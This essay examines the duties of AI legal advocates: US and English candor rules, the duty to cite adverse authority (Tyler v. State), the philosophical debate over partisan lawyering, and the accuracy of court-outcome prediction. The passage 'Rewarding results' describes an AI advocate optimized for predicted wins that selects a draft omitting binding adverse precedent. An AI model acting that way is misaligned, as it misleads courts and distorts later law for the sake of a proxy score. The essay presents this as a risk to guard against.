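# AI Legal Advocates: Optimizing for Wins, Candor to the Court, and Justice

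## What does a lawyer owe the client, and what does a lawyer owe the court?

An AI advocate is an AI system that drafts, argues, negotiates or plans on behalf of one side in a legal dispute, with or without a lawyer supervising it. Lawyers who do this work have long had two obligations. They must press the client's case, and they must not mislead the court. These obligations are usually compatible, but they conflict when telling the court more would hurt the client. How an AI advocate handles that conflict depends partly on the goal its developers gave it, and an obvious goal, such as a high win rate, doesn't include candor. The system might break a candor rule, follow every rule but still leave a judge with a false impression, or deceive nobody but harm the courts in some other way. Distinguishing these failures requires some knowledge of the rules that bind human lawyers.

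Courts in the United States, England and other common law countries use an adversary system, in which opposing parties present evidence and argument to a neutral judge or jury. The lawyers find the witnesses, choose the arguments and cross-examine the other side's witnesses, and the judge works largely with what they present. (In the inquisitorial systems of some civil law countries, the judge takes an active part in the investigation.) An adversary court therefore depends heavily on people who want a particular result.

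The standard American statement of lawyers' duties is the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted in 1983. The Model Rules bind lawyers only through the states, which adopt them, often with changes, and discipline lawyers under their own versions. Some versions stay very close to the model, such as the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), which follows it almost word for word. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a set of course materials, reprints the model text with the official comments, which contain much of the practical detail.

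### Pressing the client's case

Zealous advocacy is the lawyer's duty to press the client's case with commitment and within the law. The text of Model Rule 1.3 requires only "reasonable diligence and promptness", but under its comment, a lawyer must also take whatever lawful and ethical measures the client's cause requires and act "with zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf". Zeal was more prominent in earlier codes. Stevens, in *Defining ‘zealous representation’*, traces the word from the "warm zeal" of the ABA's 1908 Canons to the 1969 Code, which had lawyers represent clients "zealously within the bounds of law". According to Bernstein, the 1983 drafters moved it out of the rules and into the preamble and comments, and during a later revision several commentators wanted it removed from there too. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 1.3* still has "zealously" in the rule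 itself.

Even the comment does not require a lawyer to press for every advantage or use offensive tactics. The lawyer may use professional discretion in choosing how to pursue the client's case. For example, a lawyer may agree to an opponent's reasonable request for more time if the delay does not harm the client.

Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer may argue a claim or defense only if it has a basis in law and fact that is not frivolous. A good-faith argument for changing the law is enough of a legal basis. This standard is low enough that a lawyer may file a case while expecting to lose it, or before gathering all the evidence, so long as the lawyer has looked into the facts and the law and can argue the position in good faith. Criminal defense lawyers have more freedom, because they may make the prosecution prove every element of the crime whatever they think of the evidence.

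Rule 3.4 protects the opponent. A lawyer may not unlawfully destroy, alter or hide potential evidence, help a witness lie, or knowingly disobey the court's rules. The lawyer must also make a reasonable effort to comply with proper requests in discovery, the pretrial process in which each party can demand documents and testimony from the other. At trial, a lawyer may not offer a personal opinion on whether a witness is truthful or an accused person innocent. Under the rule's comment, the parties marshal the evidence "competitively", and these prohibitions keep the competition fair. A lawyer may not obstruct the opponent's search for evidence but does not have to conduct it for them.

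### Candor to the court

Rule 3.3, on candor to the tribunal, forbids a lawyer to mislead the court and, in specified cases, requires the lawyer to disclose information that hurts the client. Its main prohibitions apply to what a lawyer does "knowingly", a term that is hard to apply to software.

A lawyer may not make a false statement of fact or law to the court, and must correct an earlier one if it was material. Court papers usually present the client's assertions, so the lawyer does not need personal knowledge of everything in them. A lawyer who vouches for a fact directly, in an affidavit or in open court, must know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. Silence does not normally count as a false statement. Under the comment, failing to disclose something can sometimes amount to a misrepresentation, but the circumstances are not listed.

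A lawyer may not offer evidence the lawyer knows is false, even if the client wants it offered. A lawyer who reasonably believes evidence is false, but does not know it, may offer it or refuse. The exception is in criminal cases, where a defense lawyer must let the accused testify unless the lawyer knows the testimony will be false. Lawyers should resolve doubts about whether evidence is true in the client's favor, but a lawyer "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood".

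If a lawyer learns that testimony was false only after the witness has given it, the comment says the lawyer should first talk to the client in private, explain the duty of candor and ask for cooperation in withdrawing or correcting the evidence. If that fails, and if withdrawing from the case is impossible or would not undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court as much as is reasonably necessary, even if the information would otherwise be confidential. The duty lasts until the proceeding ends, including any appeals. After disclosure, the client may lose the case and face prosecution for perjury. The drafters required it anyway because a client could otherwise insist on silence and "coerce the lawyer into being a party to fraud on the court". Not every jurisdiction fully accepts this reasoning. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer in the District of Columbia need not correct an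 earlier false statement if doing so would reveal information that the confidentiality rule protects.

### The duty to cite the case against you

The least intuitive part of Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about law that counts against their own client. If a lawyer knows of directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction and the opponent has not disclosed it, the lawyer must do so. Such authority is usually a decided case, but the duty also covers statutes and regulations. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* traces the duty to a 1935 ethics opinion that interpreted the 1908 Canons.

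The Court of Appeals of Alaska's *Tyler v. State* (2001) shows how far the duty extends. Eugene Cyrus represented David Tyler, whose drunk-driving conviction was a felony only because of two earlier convictions. Tyler wanted to undo his pleas in the earlier cases. The appeal came to depend on whether those convictions would still count as "prior" if the state convicted him of the same offenses again. In 1998, the Alaska Supreme Court had considered much the same question in *McGhee v. State*, a dispute over a driver's license, and had ruled against the driver. Neither side cited *McGhee*. The judges found the case on their own and discovered that Cyrus had been McGhee's lawyer.

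Cyrus replied that *McGhee* was distinguishable, meaning that it differed enough from Tyler's case not to settle it. A trial judge had recently taken the same view. The appeals court accepted that this position was reasonable but fined him anyway, partly for this omission and partly for an earlier misstatement of the facts. The court held that a case can be directly adverse without deciding the matter at hand. It relied on a 1949 test from an ABA ethics committee: whether the decision contradicts a legal proposition on which the lawyer relies and "would reasonably be considered important by the judge sitting on the case". The committee also asked whether the judge might feel misled by the lawyer's implied claim to know of no opposing authority. Cyrus could have cited *McGhee* and then argued that it did not apply.

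The phrase "controlling jurisdiction" limits the duty more sharply. According to Colorado Lawyer (2018), it generally means the state in a state case, and the district or circuit where the court sits in a federal case, though a lawyer should always disclose a relevant decision of the US Supreme Court. The duty does not cover rulings from elsewhere. It is less clear whether it covers rulings by lower courts in the same state. The North Carolina State Bar's *Duty to Disclose Adverse Legal Authority* (2018) limits the duty to authority that binds the particular court, so a trial lawyer there may stay silent about another trial court's ruling. The Alaska judges stressed that the phrase is controlling *jurisdiction*, not controlling *authority*. Their test is based on a ruling's importance, so it might well cover some rulings that North Carolina leaves out. The court did not have to settle this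 in *Tyler*, because *McGhee* came from the state's highest court.

Some lawyers dislike the duty to disclose controlling adverse authority. *Writing Matters* describes a federal case in which a lawyer argued that it would chill zealous advocacy. The judge called this view "sadly skewed" and ordered the lawyers to take ten extra hours of ethics training. A more practical objection is that the duty is hard to enforce. Legal ethics professor Susan Saab Fortney told the ABA Journal that a regulator has to prove what the lawyer knew, and some of the published cases resemble Cyrus's, where the lawyer had personally worked on the case left out.

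### Why the duty is weaker for facts

No similar rule makes a lawyer volunteer damaging facts. Under the comments to Rule 3.3, an advocate is ordinarily responsible for presenting only one side, because the opponent is expected to present the other. The opponent can use discovery to find the facts it needs. Confidentiality is another reason not to require disclosure, based on the assumption in the preamble to the Model Rules that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to follow the law, when they know their conversations with a lawyer are private.

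A mistake about law, unlike most mistakes about fact, can affect later cases. The Alaska judges pointed out that if a lawyer hides adverse authority and the court misses it, the resulting decision may be wrong and, if published, will bind later courts. A mistaken finding about who ran a red light mostly harms the people in that case. The comment to Rule 3.3 describes legal argument as a discussion about which legal premises properly apply, which is hard to have if one participant is hiding them.

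American civil procedure once required parties to disclose more facts. Under an earlier version of Federal Rule 26, they had to disclose witnesses and documents relevant to disputed facts that the pleadings alleged in detail, even if the material helped only the opponent. *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* explains that a change effective in 2000 ended that obligation. Without a request, a party must now generally disclose only what it may use to support its own case.

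The main exception is for hearings where the other side is absent, which lawyers call *ex parte*. For example, someone seeking an emergency order to stop a neighbor from demolishing a wall may see a judge before the neighbor knows about the request. Because nobody is there to give the other side of the story, the lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows that will help the judge make an informed decision, including those that hurt the client's case.

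### One lawyer, three discoveries

Take an imaginary case in a Missouri state court. A customer sues a storage company after water ruins her furniture. The company's lawyer plans to rely on a clause in the contract in which customers give up the right to sue. While preparing, the lawyer finds three things:

- a Missouri Supreme Court decision refusing to enforce a very similar clause
- a Kansas appeals court decision that reaches the same result
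- an internal email showing that the manager knew about the leaking roof a month before the storm

The customer's lawyer has cited neither decision and has made no discovery request that covers the email.

The lawyer must disclose the Missouri decision because it comes from the controlling jurisdiction, it contradicts the argument, and the lawyer knows about it. This is true even if the lawyer sincerely thinks the facts differ. The company's brief can cite the decision and explain why storage contracts deserve different treatment. The client also needs to hear about the decision. In *Tyler*, the Court of Appeals of Alaska cited an Indiana case in which a lawyer breached the duty to keep a client informed by recommending an appeal without mentioning the ruling against it.

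The lawyer can leave the Kansas decision out of the brief, because Kansas law does not control a Missouri court and Rule 3.3 does not require an impartial survey of the law. But the lawyer may not write that no court has ever refused to enforce such a clause, because that would be a false statement of law. An advocate can still mislead a court without breaking the rules. A brief that cites five out-of-state decisions favoring the company and omits the Kansas one could contain no false sentence, yet leave the judge believing that courts elsewhere agree.

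The lawyer does not have to volunteer the email either, unless a court order or procedural rule requires it. The lawyer must produce it if a proper request covers it, and may not delete it or help the company delete it where that would be unlawful. If the manager plans to testify at trial that nobody knew about the leak, the email gives the lawyer strong reason to think the testimony is false, and if the lawyer knows it is false, Rule 3.3 forbids offering it. If the company went to a judge without the other side present, say for an urgent order letting it throw out the ruined furniture, the lawyer would have to reveal the email if it was material to that decision.

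### England and Wales, and the prosecutor

In England and Wales, the Bar Standards Board's Handbook gives barristers, the specialist courtroom advocates, a duty to the court to act with independence in the interests of justice. Under the Handbook, that duty overrides any inconsistent obligation except those under the criminal law. A barrister must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and must take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before it. In *Tyler*, the Alaska judges wrote that British barristers must cite all relevant law, favorable or not, while the duty of Alaska lawyers is narrower.

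Two of the three answers in the storage case could therefore change. An English barrister could not leave out a relevant decision merely because it did not bind the court. The email would probably be disclosed too. When an English civil court orders standard disclosure, each party must disclose documents that damage its own case, even if the opponent does not suspect they exist.

In England, a barrister's duty to the court comes first, but it does not always require more disclosure than the American rules do. If the court will be misled unless a barrister reveals something confidential, the barrister asks the client for permission. If the client refuses, the barrister must leave the case and keep the secret. Under the Model Rules, an American lawyer whose client has given false evidence may have to tell the judge.

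Prosecutors have different duties from private lawyers, even within the United States. The ABA's standards for prosecutors, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Special Topics in Ethics*, make it their primary duty "to seek justice within the bounds of the law, not merely to convict". A private lawyer may pursue a weak claim that is not frivolous, but a prosecutor must drop a charge that the prosecutor knows to lack probable cause. Unlike a private lawyer, a prosecutor must also give the defense, in good time and without being asked, all known evidence that tends to show innocence or reduce the seriousness of the offense, under Rule 3.8. A prosecutor who later learns of new, credible and material evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent must promptly disclose it. An AI advocate built for private litigants would therefore be unsuitable for a prosecutor's office.

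### Rewarding results

The legal profession has some experience with tying rewards to results. Rule 1.5 generally allows contingent fees, which depend on the outcome of the case, so an injury lawyer can take a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. But a lawyer may not charge such a fee for defending a criminal case or securing a divorce, and in most American jurisdictions nobody may pay an expert witness that way. Prosecutors do not receive contingent fees, but people judge them by conviction rates, which leave out the cases a good prosecutor declines to bring. Open Casebook notes that the Philadelphia prosecutor Larry Krasner has proposed other measures of success.

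With an AI system, the link between reward and behavior is more direct. Developers can train a system by scoring its drafts, using a computer or human raters, and running an algorithm that adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of draft more likely. Selection has a similar effect without changing those settings, as when a developer keeps the best-scoring version of a system, a program picks the best of twenty drafts, or a law firm buys the tool with the best record. Because real judgments can take years, the score might come from outcome prediction, which means estimating from data how a court will decide a case or motion. A predicted win would then be a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of the real goal. Suppose that two drafts for the storage company differ only in whether they cite the Missouri decision, and that the one without it gets a higher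 predicted chance of winning. A process based only on that prediction will select the draft that breaks Rule 3.3. To prevent that draft from being filed, developers would have to make the score account for the omission, or a lawyer would have to catch it.

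## Why would a just legal system want lawyers who try to win for either side?

The conduct rules let lawyers argue for clients they think deserve to lose. A common justification compares a trial to a sports match. In the version explained on AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer readers' questions, lawyers bring about just outcomes by trying to win, much as soccer players make a match exciting by trying to win. Both must respect limits, such as not bribing the referee or the judge. The comparison works only if contests between lawyers tend to produce justice, and people mean different things by that word.

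The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Macaulay asked whether a man in a lawyer's wig should do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it wicked to do for an empire. But according to *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017), there was little sustained theory about the morality of the lawyer's role before the 1970s. Much of the debate since has concerned what philosophers call the standard conception of that role, which has three principles. Partisanship requires the lawyer to pursue the client's lawful interests zealously. Neutrality requires the lawyer not to judge whether the client's aims are morally good. Nonaccountability means that nobody may morally blame the lawyer for lawfully helping a client do something wrong.

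Wendel describes a milder version of the standard conception, in which critics may challenge a lawyer's choice of client but not the lawful tactics the lawyer uses afterwards. The legal scholar Ted Schneyer argued that nothing about the standard conception was standard. The conception is still a useful starting point, because both its defenders and its critics have had to say what they think lawyers are for.

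### A debt that comes too late

Suppose Ruth lent $30,000 to Paul, her former employer, who signed a note promising to repay it. State law gives lenders six years to sue. Ruth spent much of that time nursing her husband, and she sues three months late. Paul, who is well off, tells his lawyer in private that he borrowed the money and never paid it back.

A limitation period is a deadline for bringing a lawsuit. Legislatures set these deadlines because witnesses forget, documents disappear and people need to be able to stop worrying about old claims. An American judge will not normally apply the deadline unless the defendant raises it. If Paul's lawyer raises it, Ruth will probably get nothing. The lawyer will not have lied or hidden anything, and Paul can admit the loan and still win. The rules on candor therefore do not settle whether the lawyer should raise the deadline. Under the standard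 conception, the lawyer should do so if Paul wants to, and nobody may blame the lawyer for it.

Whether this outcome is just depends on which of three meanings of justice is meant. Justice can mean a correct result, where the court finds out what happened and gives each side what the merits call for. In that sense, Ruth should get her money back because she lent it. Justice can also mean fair procedure, where both sides can put their case to a neutral judge under rules fixed in advance. Ruth can have that even if she loses. Or it can mean respect for rights, where the court and the lawyers honor what each party is entitled to. Here the rights conflict, because the note entitles Ruth to repayment and the statute entitles Paul to be free of old claims. The answer also depends on whether "rights" includes moral rights or only legal ones.

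### Do partisan lawyers help a judge decide correctly?

The best-known argument that a just legal system should have lawyers who try to win for either side is in a 1958 report by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall, written for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. Lawry, a scholar of legal ethics, considers the report the best description of the profession's central moral tradition.

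Fuller and Randall asked what would happen if a judge had to work without advocates. The judge would need some idea of what the dispute was about before knowing which evidence to look for. Early evidence would seem to fit a familiar pattern, and the judge would label the case accordingly, then tend to notice whatever confirmed the label. Even an honest and hardworking judge could make this mistake, because nobody can investigate without a starting guess. Opposing lawyers keep the judge from settling on a label before hearing the best version of each side. A lawyer who argued less forcefully after privately deciding that the client was in the wrong would be taking part of the decision away from the judge.

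In Ruth's case, a judge who saw a signed note and an unpaid loan might quickly conclude that a rich man was dodging a debt. Paul's lawyer can make the judge consider when the loan fell due and why the legislature set a deadline. But if both sides agree on the dates, there is little risk that the judge will decide too early. The argument is therefore a good reason for somebody to present Paul's side of an open question, but a weaker reason for a lawyer to defeat a claim when nothing about it is in doubt. Fuller and Randall also wrote that lawyers fail in their role when the desire to win leads them to "muddy the headwaters of decision".

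Fuller (1978) also argued from fair procedure. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, he held that a court is distinctive because the people affected can take part in the decision by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He rejected the suggestion that a court needs only a judge and a chance to appear, which would make it irrelevant whether people offered evidence, appealed to emotion or asked the judge to throw dice. Most people cannot present proofs and arguments well without help, so both lawyers contribute to a fair procedure, whoever wins.

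In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) disputed the claim that the adversary system produces correct results. Marvin Frankel had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years, and he thought the system gave truth too low a priority. A judge is supposed to find out what happened, while an advocate is supposed to win without breaking the law. If two sides disagree about whether a driver ran a red light, one of them is wrong, and that side's lawyer is trying to make the court believe something false. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it can also make an honest witness look unreliable. Lawyers also avoid learning too much, because what they actually know restricts what they may do. Frankel pointed out that historians and doctors, who also have to establish facts, use no method like this.

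He wanted to require lawyers to report relevant evidence they did not plan to use, unless a privilege protected it. He did not expect judges to fix the problem by asking more questions. An American trial judge has not investigated the case and sees it, he wrote, from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". A judge who intervenes may expose one side's secret without suspecting that the other side has one too. He also doubted that better training for trial lawyers would help much, since some of the skills they would learn are skills of concealment.

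Frankel's evidence was mostly his own experience and conversations with other judges, and he admitted that his general statements were "neither quantified nor tightly documented". He also accepted that truth is not the only goal. For example, courts must acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. His objection hardly applies to the deadline, since Paul's lawyer can win without disputing any facts. It would apply if the lawyer also cross-examined Ruth to make the judge doubt that she had lent the money.

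A lawyer who does something that would normally be wrong often defends it by saying that the role required it, and that the role is part of a system that finds the truth and protects rights. The philosopher David Luban calls this the "adversary system excuse" and argues that it can be only as good as the system. Luban and Wendel accept most of the case for partisanship in arguments about law, where there are no witnesses to discredit and the judge benefits from hearing both sides at their strongest. They are much more doubtful about partisanship in arguments about facts. Researchers cannot easily count the courts' mistakes, because the truth usually stays hidden when a court fails to find it.

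Luban and Wendel ask us to imagine choosing between two jobs. We would not hire a lawyer to argue for each one using every trick they knew, including hiding important facts. This is a good reason to doubt that partisan argument is generally the best way to find things out, but the comparison with a lawsuit is not entirely fair. Someone choosing a job can ask impartial friends for advice, while people in a lawsuit have opposing interests and may reasonably distrust an official who investigates for both of them, particularly if one of them is fighting the government.

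Outside criminal defense, Luban finds only a modest, practical case for the adversary system, which is that no alternative is clearly better and replacing it would be costly. That might justify keeping the system, but he does not think it excuses lawyers who seriously harm innocent people. He proposes "moral activism", in which lawyers discuss the morality of a case with their clients. Paul's lawyer would tell him that he ought to repay Ruth, and might refuse to represent him if he would not. Luban counts Ruth's moral claims as well as her legal ones, so he does not think that winning in a fair procedure settles the matter.

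### The client's rights, and the client who lies

The law professor Monroe Freedman defended partisan lawyering mainly as a protection for individual rights. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), he argued that an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society in which those rights are central. For example, the government must prove a criminal charge beyond a reasonable doubt and may not force the accused to testify. Few defendants could make good use of these protections without a lawyer. In this view, if the prosecution cannot prove its case and the jury acquits a guilty person, the system has not failed.

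Freedman's most controversial argument was about perjury. In *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer* (1966), he considered what a lawyer should do if a client insists on lying in court. The lawyer is supposed to learn everything relevant to the defense, keep the client's secrets and be candid with the judge, but cannot do all three. Freedman chose to give up candor because he thought that if lawyers reported their clients, clients would stop confiding in them, and an innocent client might hold back a fact that could have helped. Lawyers might also stop asking questions to avoid learning anything they would have to disclose. He thought the lawyer should try to talk the client out of lying but, if that failed, should present the testimony in the usual way.

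Warren Burger, then a federal appeals judge, and two other federal judges filed disciplinary complaints against Freedman. The charges were dismissed after four months of hearings and deliberations, Freedman recalls in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (2008). Burger later became Chief Justice and wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), which held that a lawyer had not violated a client's right to counsel by threatening to report planned perjury. Model Rule 3.3 also rejects Freedman's answer. The courts and the bar were unwilling to accept false testimony for the sake of trust between lawyer and client, but neither the opinion nor the rule shows that Freedman was wrong about what clients would do.

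Frankel complained that Freedman had mounted "a passionate defense where nobody has undertaken an attack". Critics like Frankel wanted to change how lawyers conducted cases, not abolish the rights of accused people. This reply seems right for disputes like Ruth's. Paul is not facing prison, and Ruth has none of the government's power. Trust is a good reason for Paul's lawyer to keep his admission secret, but it does not show that the lawyer should use the deadline against Ruth.

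A broader argument from rights does cover Paul. Stephen Pepper, another defender of the standard conception, argued that people are entitled to make their own choices within the law, and often can't do so without a lawyer. If Paul's lawyer disapproved of the defense and quietly left it out, Paul could lose $30,000 without ever learning that he had a choice. This is a strong objection to lawyers who secretly hold back, but a weaker one to Luban, whose lawyer would tell Paul about the defense and argue with him about using it.

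Luban and Wendel test the argument from client choice against the litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. When some of them sued, the manufacturer's lawyers asked about their sexual practices and hygiene and demanded the names of their sexual partners. The stated purpose was to find other causes of infection, and the judge allowed the questions. But according to Luban and Wendel, everyone understood that the real purpose was intimidation, and many women dropped their cases. They argue that a lawyer who humiliates an injured woman to help a client has still humiliated her. They cite the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who argued that a professional description of an act does not erase the ordinary one, just as a home run can also break a neighbor's window. They add that the client was a corporation, which has no human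 dignity for its lawyers to protect.

Many critics of the standard conception make an exception for criminal defense, where the state threatens a person's liberty. William Simon, one of the earliest critics, argues in *The Ethics of Criminal Defense* that the usual reasons for this exception do not justify more aggressive advocacy there.

### Can a job change what is right?

In a 1975 article, the philosopher and civil rights lawyer Richard Wasserstrom asked how a role could make it acceptable to ignore things that would normally matter. Some roles clearly do, and notes for an MIT OpenCourseWare ethics class give two of his examples: parents may favor their own children over needier ones, and scientists may pursue knowledge without considering how others will use it. But lawyers have an unusually wide exemption. In a passage reprinted in Lee's *Roles and Moral Irrelevance* (2010), Wasserstrom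 describes the lawyer's "required indifference" to many ends and consequences that would otherwise have undeniable moral importance. He worried that this made lawyers "at best systematically amoral".

Wasserstrom did not think comparing lawyers with doctors helped much. In an extract in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, he says that trying to cure disease is good in itself, unlike trying to win every lawsuit. A doctor can treat Paul without hurting Ruth, but a lawyer who wins for Paul does so at Ruth's expense. The lawyer also has to argue that Paul should win. Wasserstrom was concerned about everyone the lawyer affects, whatever their legal rights, but he did not claim to have worked out when a role should override that concern.

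Charles Fried gave one answer in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He asked whether the working life of a lawyer who scrupulously obeys the rules deserves moral respect. He thought it does, because a lawyer is like a friend for a special purpose. People are allowed to care more about their friends than about strangers, so long as they respect the strangers' rights. If Paul's brother had known about the deadline and told him, few people would call the brother wicked. Fried argued that when a lawyer lawfully helps a client, any resulting injustice is "wholly institutional", and in Paul's case the legislature is responsible for the deadline.

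Fried argues that a lawyer's reason for helping a client is personal loyalty. His defense is unusual because it does not depend on showing that the lawyer promotes justice. Kennedy (2025), in a tribute to him, quotes his remark that "[j]ustice is not all". In Fried's view, people may reserve some of their concern for whomever they choose, though rights limit what the lawyer may do for the client.

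Critics objected to Fried's comparison of a lawyer to a friend. Susan Wolf replied that if you adopt a friend's interests as your own, you become morally responsible for them. Simon complained that a lawyer normally takes money for this friendship, which made it sound more like prostitution. The law professors Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff thought the comparison worked only because Fried had defined friendship so narrowly that his idea of a friend already resembled a lawyer.

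Moorhead and Cahill-O'Callaghan studied the values of commercial lawyers to see whether their zeal came from concern for clients. The data were consistent with the more zealous lawyers being more self-interested. That counts against Fried's description of the lawyer as a devoted friend, at least for commercial lawyers, although selfish lawyers can still do the right thing. The description does seem to fit some lawyers. Luban has taught law students who represented asylum seekers and victims of domestic violence, and they often became so involved in their clients' lives that their teachers had to warn them about boundaries.

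Friendship might explain why a lawyer should be loyal to Paul after agreeing to represent him, but it is harder to see why befriending a stranger to help him avoid an honest debt would be good.

### Should lawyers be loyal to the law instead?

From about the 2000s, several writers, including W. Bradley Wendel, argued that friendship was the wrong model because courts are political institutions. People in a free society disagree about morality but still have to live together, so they need a way to settle disputes without agreeing about what is right. In *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*, Wendel argues that law provides such a settlement, and that legal ethics therefore differs from ordinary ethics. Lawyers should not reopen the settlement by acting on their own moral views.

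This is a good argument for raising the deadline as a defense in Ruth and Paul's case. Some people think a debtor should always pay, and others think a lender who waits too long has given up the claim. The legislature chose six years, and both parties could have known that. A lawyer who refused to use the deadline would be replacing the legislature's answer with their own. Wendel relies mostly on fair procedure and the legal rights that result from it.

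Wendel's position also limits what lawyers may do for clients, because he thinks they owe their loyalty to the law. A lawyer should pursue what the client is legally entitled to, which may be less than the client wants. Suppose Paul had signed a new promise to pay last year, and that restarted the six years under state law. If he asked for advice, a lawyer who followed Wendel's view would have to tell him the six years had restarted, even if he was hoping to hear that he was safe. Wendel applies the same principle to the US government lawyers who wrote secret opinions approving torture by the CIA after the September 11 attacks. In his view, they were supposed to say what the law allowed, but they acted as if their job was to find a way for their client to do what it wanted.

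Luban replies that taking a job does not remove a person's moral responsibility. The limitation case gives this some support. The law allows Paul to rely on the deadline but does not require him to, so a lawyer who urges him to pay Ruth is not defying the legislature. Wendel treats the duties of the role as presumptive, so he allows exceptions, but he thinks these should be rare. If lawyers often refused lawful help on moral grounds, people with unpopular aims would have fewer legal rights in practice. He and Alice Woolley have also argued that critics expect an unrealistic amount of moral judgment from lawyers, who could not do their work if they agonized over every client.

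Simon takes a position between these two. In the 1970s he wanted lawyers to be guided largely by their personal morality, but he later abandoned this view. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), he argued that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice given the circumstances of the case. By justice he meant legal merit, including the purposes behind the rules, so his lawyer aims for results that are correct by legal standards.

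Paul's lawyer would therefore have to ask what the deadline is for. If it is meant to protect people from claims they can no longer disprove, Paul does not need that protection, because he signed the note and admits the debt. If it is meant to let people stop worrying about old debts, he has a better case for using it. The lawyer would also consider how well the court was likely to work. If Ruth had a good lawyer, Paul's lawyer could leave more to Ruth, her lawyer and the judge. If she had no lawyer and had overlooked an exception that would save her claim, Simon would expect Paul's lawyer to take more responsibility for the result.

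The obvious worry is that this turns lawyers into judges who have heard mainly one side and are paid by it. Paul could also get a different answer from the lawyer next door. Simon points out that judges and prosecutors already use this kind of discretion. But neither is supposed to be on a private client's side, and Fuller and Randall's warning about deciding too early applies to lawyers at least as much as to judges.

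### Legal rights and other advantages

The philosopher Tim Dare defends the standard conception but thinks many lawyers misunderstand how much zeal it requires. *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers* (2004) distinguishes mere-zeal, the pursuit of a client's legal rights, from hyper-zeal, the pursuit of every advantage the law can be made to yield. He argues that the lawyer's role requires only mere-zeal, which can still be vigorous and one-sided. A lawyer need not believe that the client deserves to win, but must ask whether the law entitles the client to what the lawyer is seeking.

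Raising the deadline looks like mere-zeal, because the statute gives Paul a defense and his lawyer is claiming it. Suppose instead that Ruth had sued on time, and Paul's lawyer had demanded thousands of irrelevant documents in the hope that she would run out of money. The law allows document requests so that the parties can prepare for trial, and Paul has no right to win by draining Ruth's funds. This would be hyper-zeal even if no judge punished it. Dare can therefore accept that Ruth may lose a just claim without defending every tactic a lawyer might use to defeat it.

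It is hard to decide which advantages are rights. The judge in the Dalkon Shield litigation allowed the humiliating questions. If a legal right is whatever a court permits, the manufacturer had a right to ask them, and very little would count as "hyper-zeal". If a right instead depends on the procedure's purpose, Dare's lawyer must do some of the same interpretation as Simon's, with some of the same uncertainty. Dare's lawyer still has the easier job, because it is usually easier to work out the purpose of discovery than who ought to win.

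Whether it is legitimate to rely on the deadline can depend on why Ruth was late. If she was late for reasons of her own, Paul's lawyer is using a right that the legislature gave to every debtor. But suppose the lawyer drew out settlement talks until the six years ran out, and Paul never intended to settle. Paul would be raising the same defense, but some courts would refuse to let him use it.

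## How well can the outcome of a court case be predicted?

Before Paul decides whether to rely on the deadline, he will want to know how the court is likely to rule. Lawyers have always made such forecasts, mostly from experience. Outcome prediction makes them from data, so a computer can easily produce thousands. A developer who trains or selects an AI advocate by its predicted wins needs to know how often these forecasts are right.

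An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would get on the same cases. Suppose judges dismiss nine out of ten late claims on promissory notes. Always predicting dismissal would be right 90% of the time, so a model with 85% accuracy would do worse than that rule. If judges dismissed only half of these claims, the rule would be right 50% of the time, and a model with 65% accuracy would have learned something about which claims get dismissed.

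### Early work on two famous courts

In 2004, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court cases, compared with 59% for leading academics. That model worked only for one group of nine justices. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tried to build one that would work for any term. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, the model learned only from earlier terms. Its inputs included the legal issue, the lower court and each justice's voting history, but not the parties' briefs.

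The model correctly predicted whether the Court would reverse in 70.2% of cases. A common rule of thumb among lawyers, always guessing that the Court will reverse, would have been right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms studied, but for most of its history the Court reversed much less often. Katz and his co-authors therefore compared their model with a more flexible rule, which predicted whichever result had been more common over the previous ten terms. That rule was right 67.5% of the time. They chose ten terms because that number worked nearly best over the whole period, so the rule had some benefit of hindsight. Even so, the model used about 1,500 columns of data and beat the rule by less than three percentage points. Its advantage also shrank in the most recent years, under Chief Justice John Roberts.

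The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 584 of the court's cases about torture, fair trials and private life. They counted the words and short phrases in each judgment and trained an algorithm to predict from those counts whether the court had found a violation. The algorithm was right 79% of the time. They had chosen equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

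The court's real decisions are not so evenly divided. In *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, Chen (2018) commented on a later model of the same court by Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling, which was right 75% of the time on average. About 80% of the decisions Chen counted had found a violation, so always guessing "violation" would have been right more often.

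If 800 of 1,000 cases were violations, a model that correctly classified 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations would get 790 cases right, while always guessing "violation" would get 800 right. The model would still be useful for finding non-violations, because it would identify 158 of the 200, while always guessing "violation" would identify none. But it would also misclassify 168 violations as non-violations, so its predictions that a state would win would be right slightly less than half the time.

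### Predicting a decision from the decision

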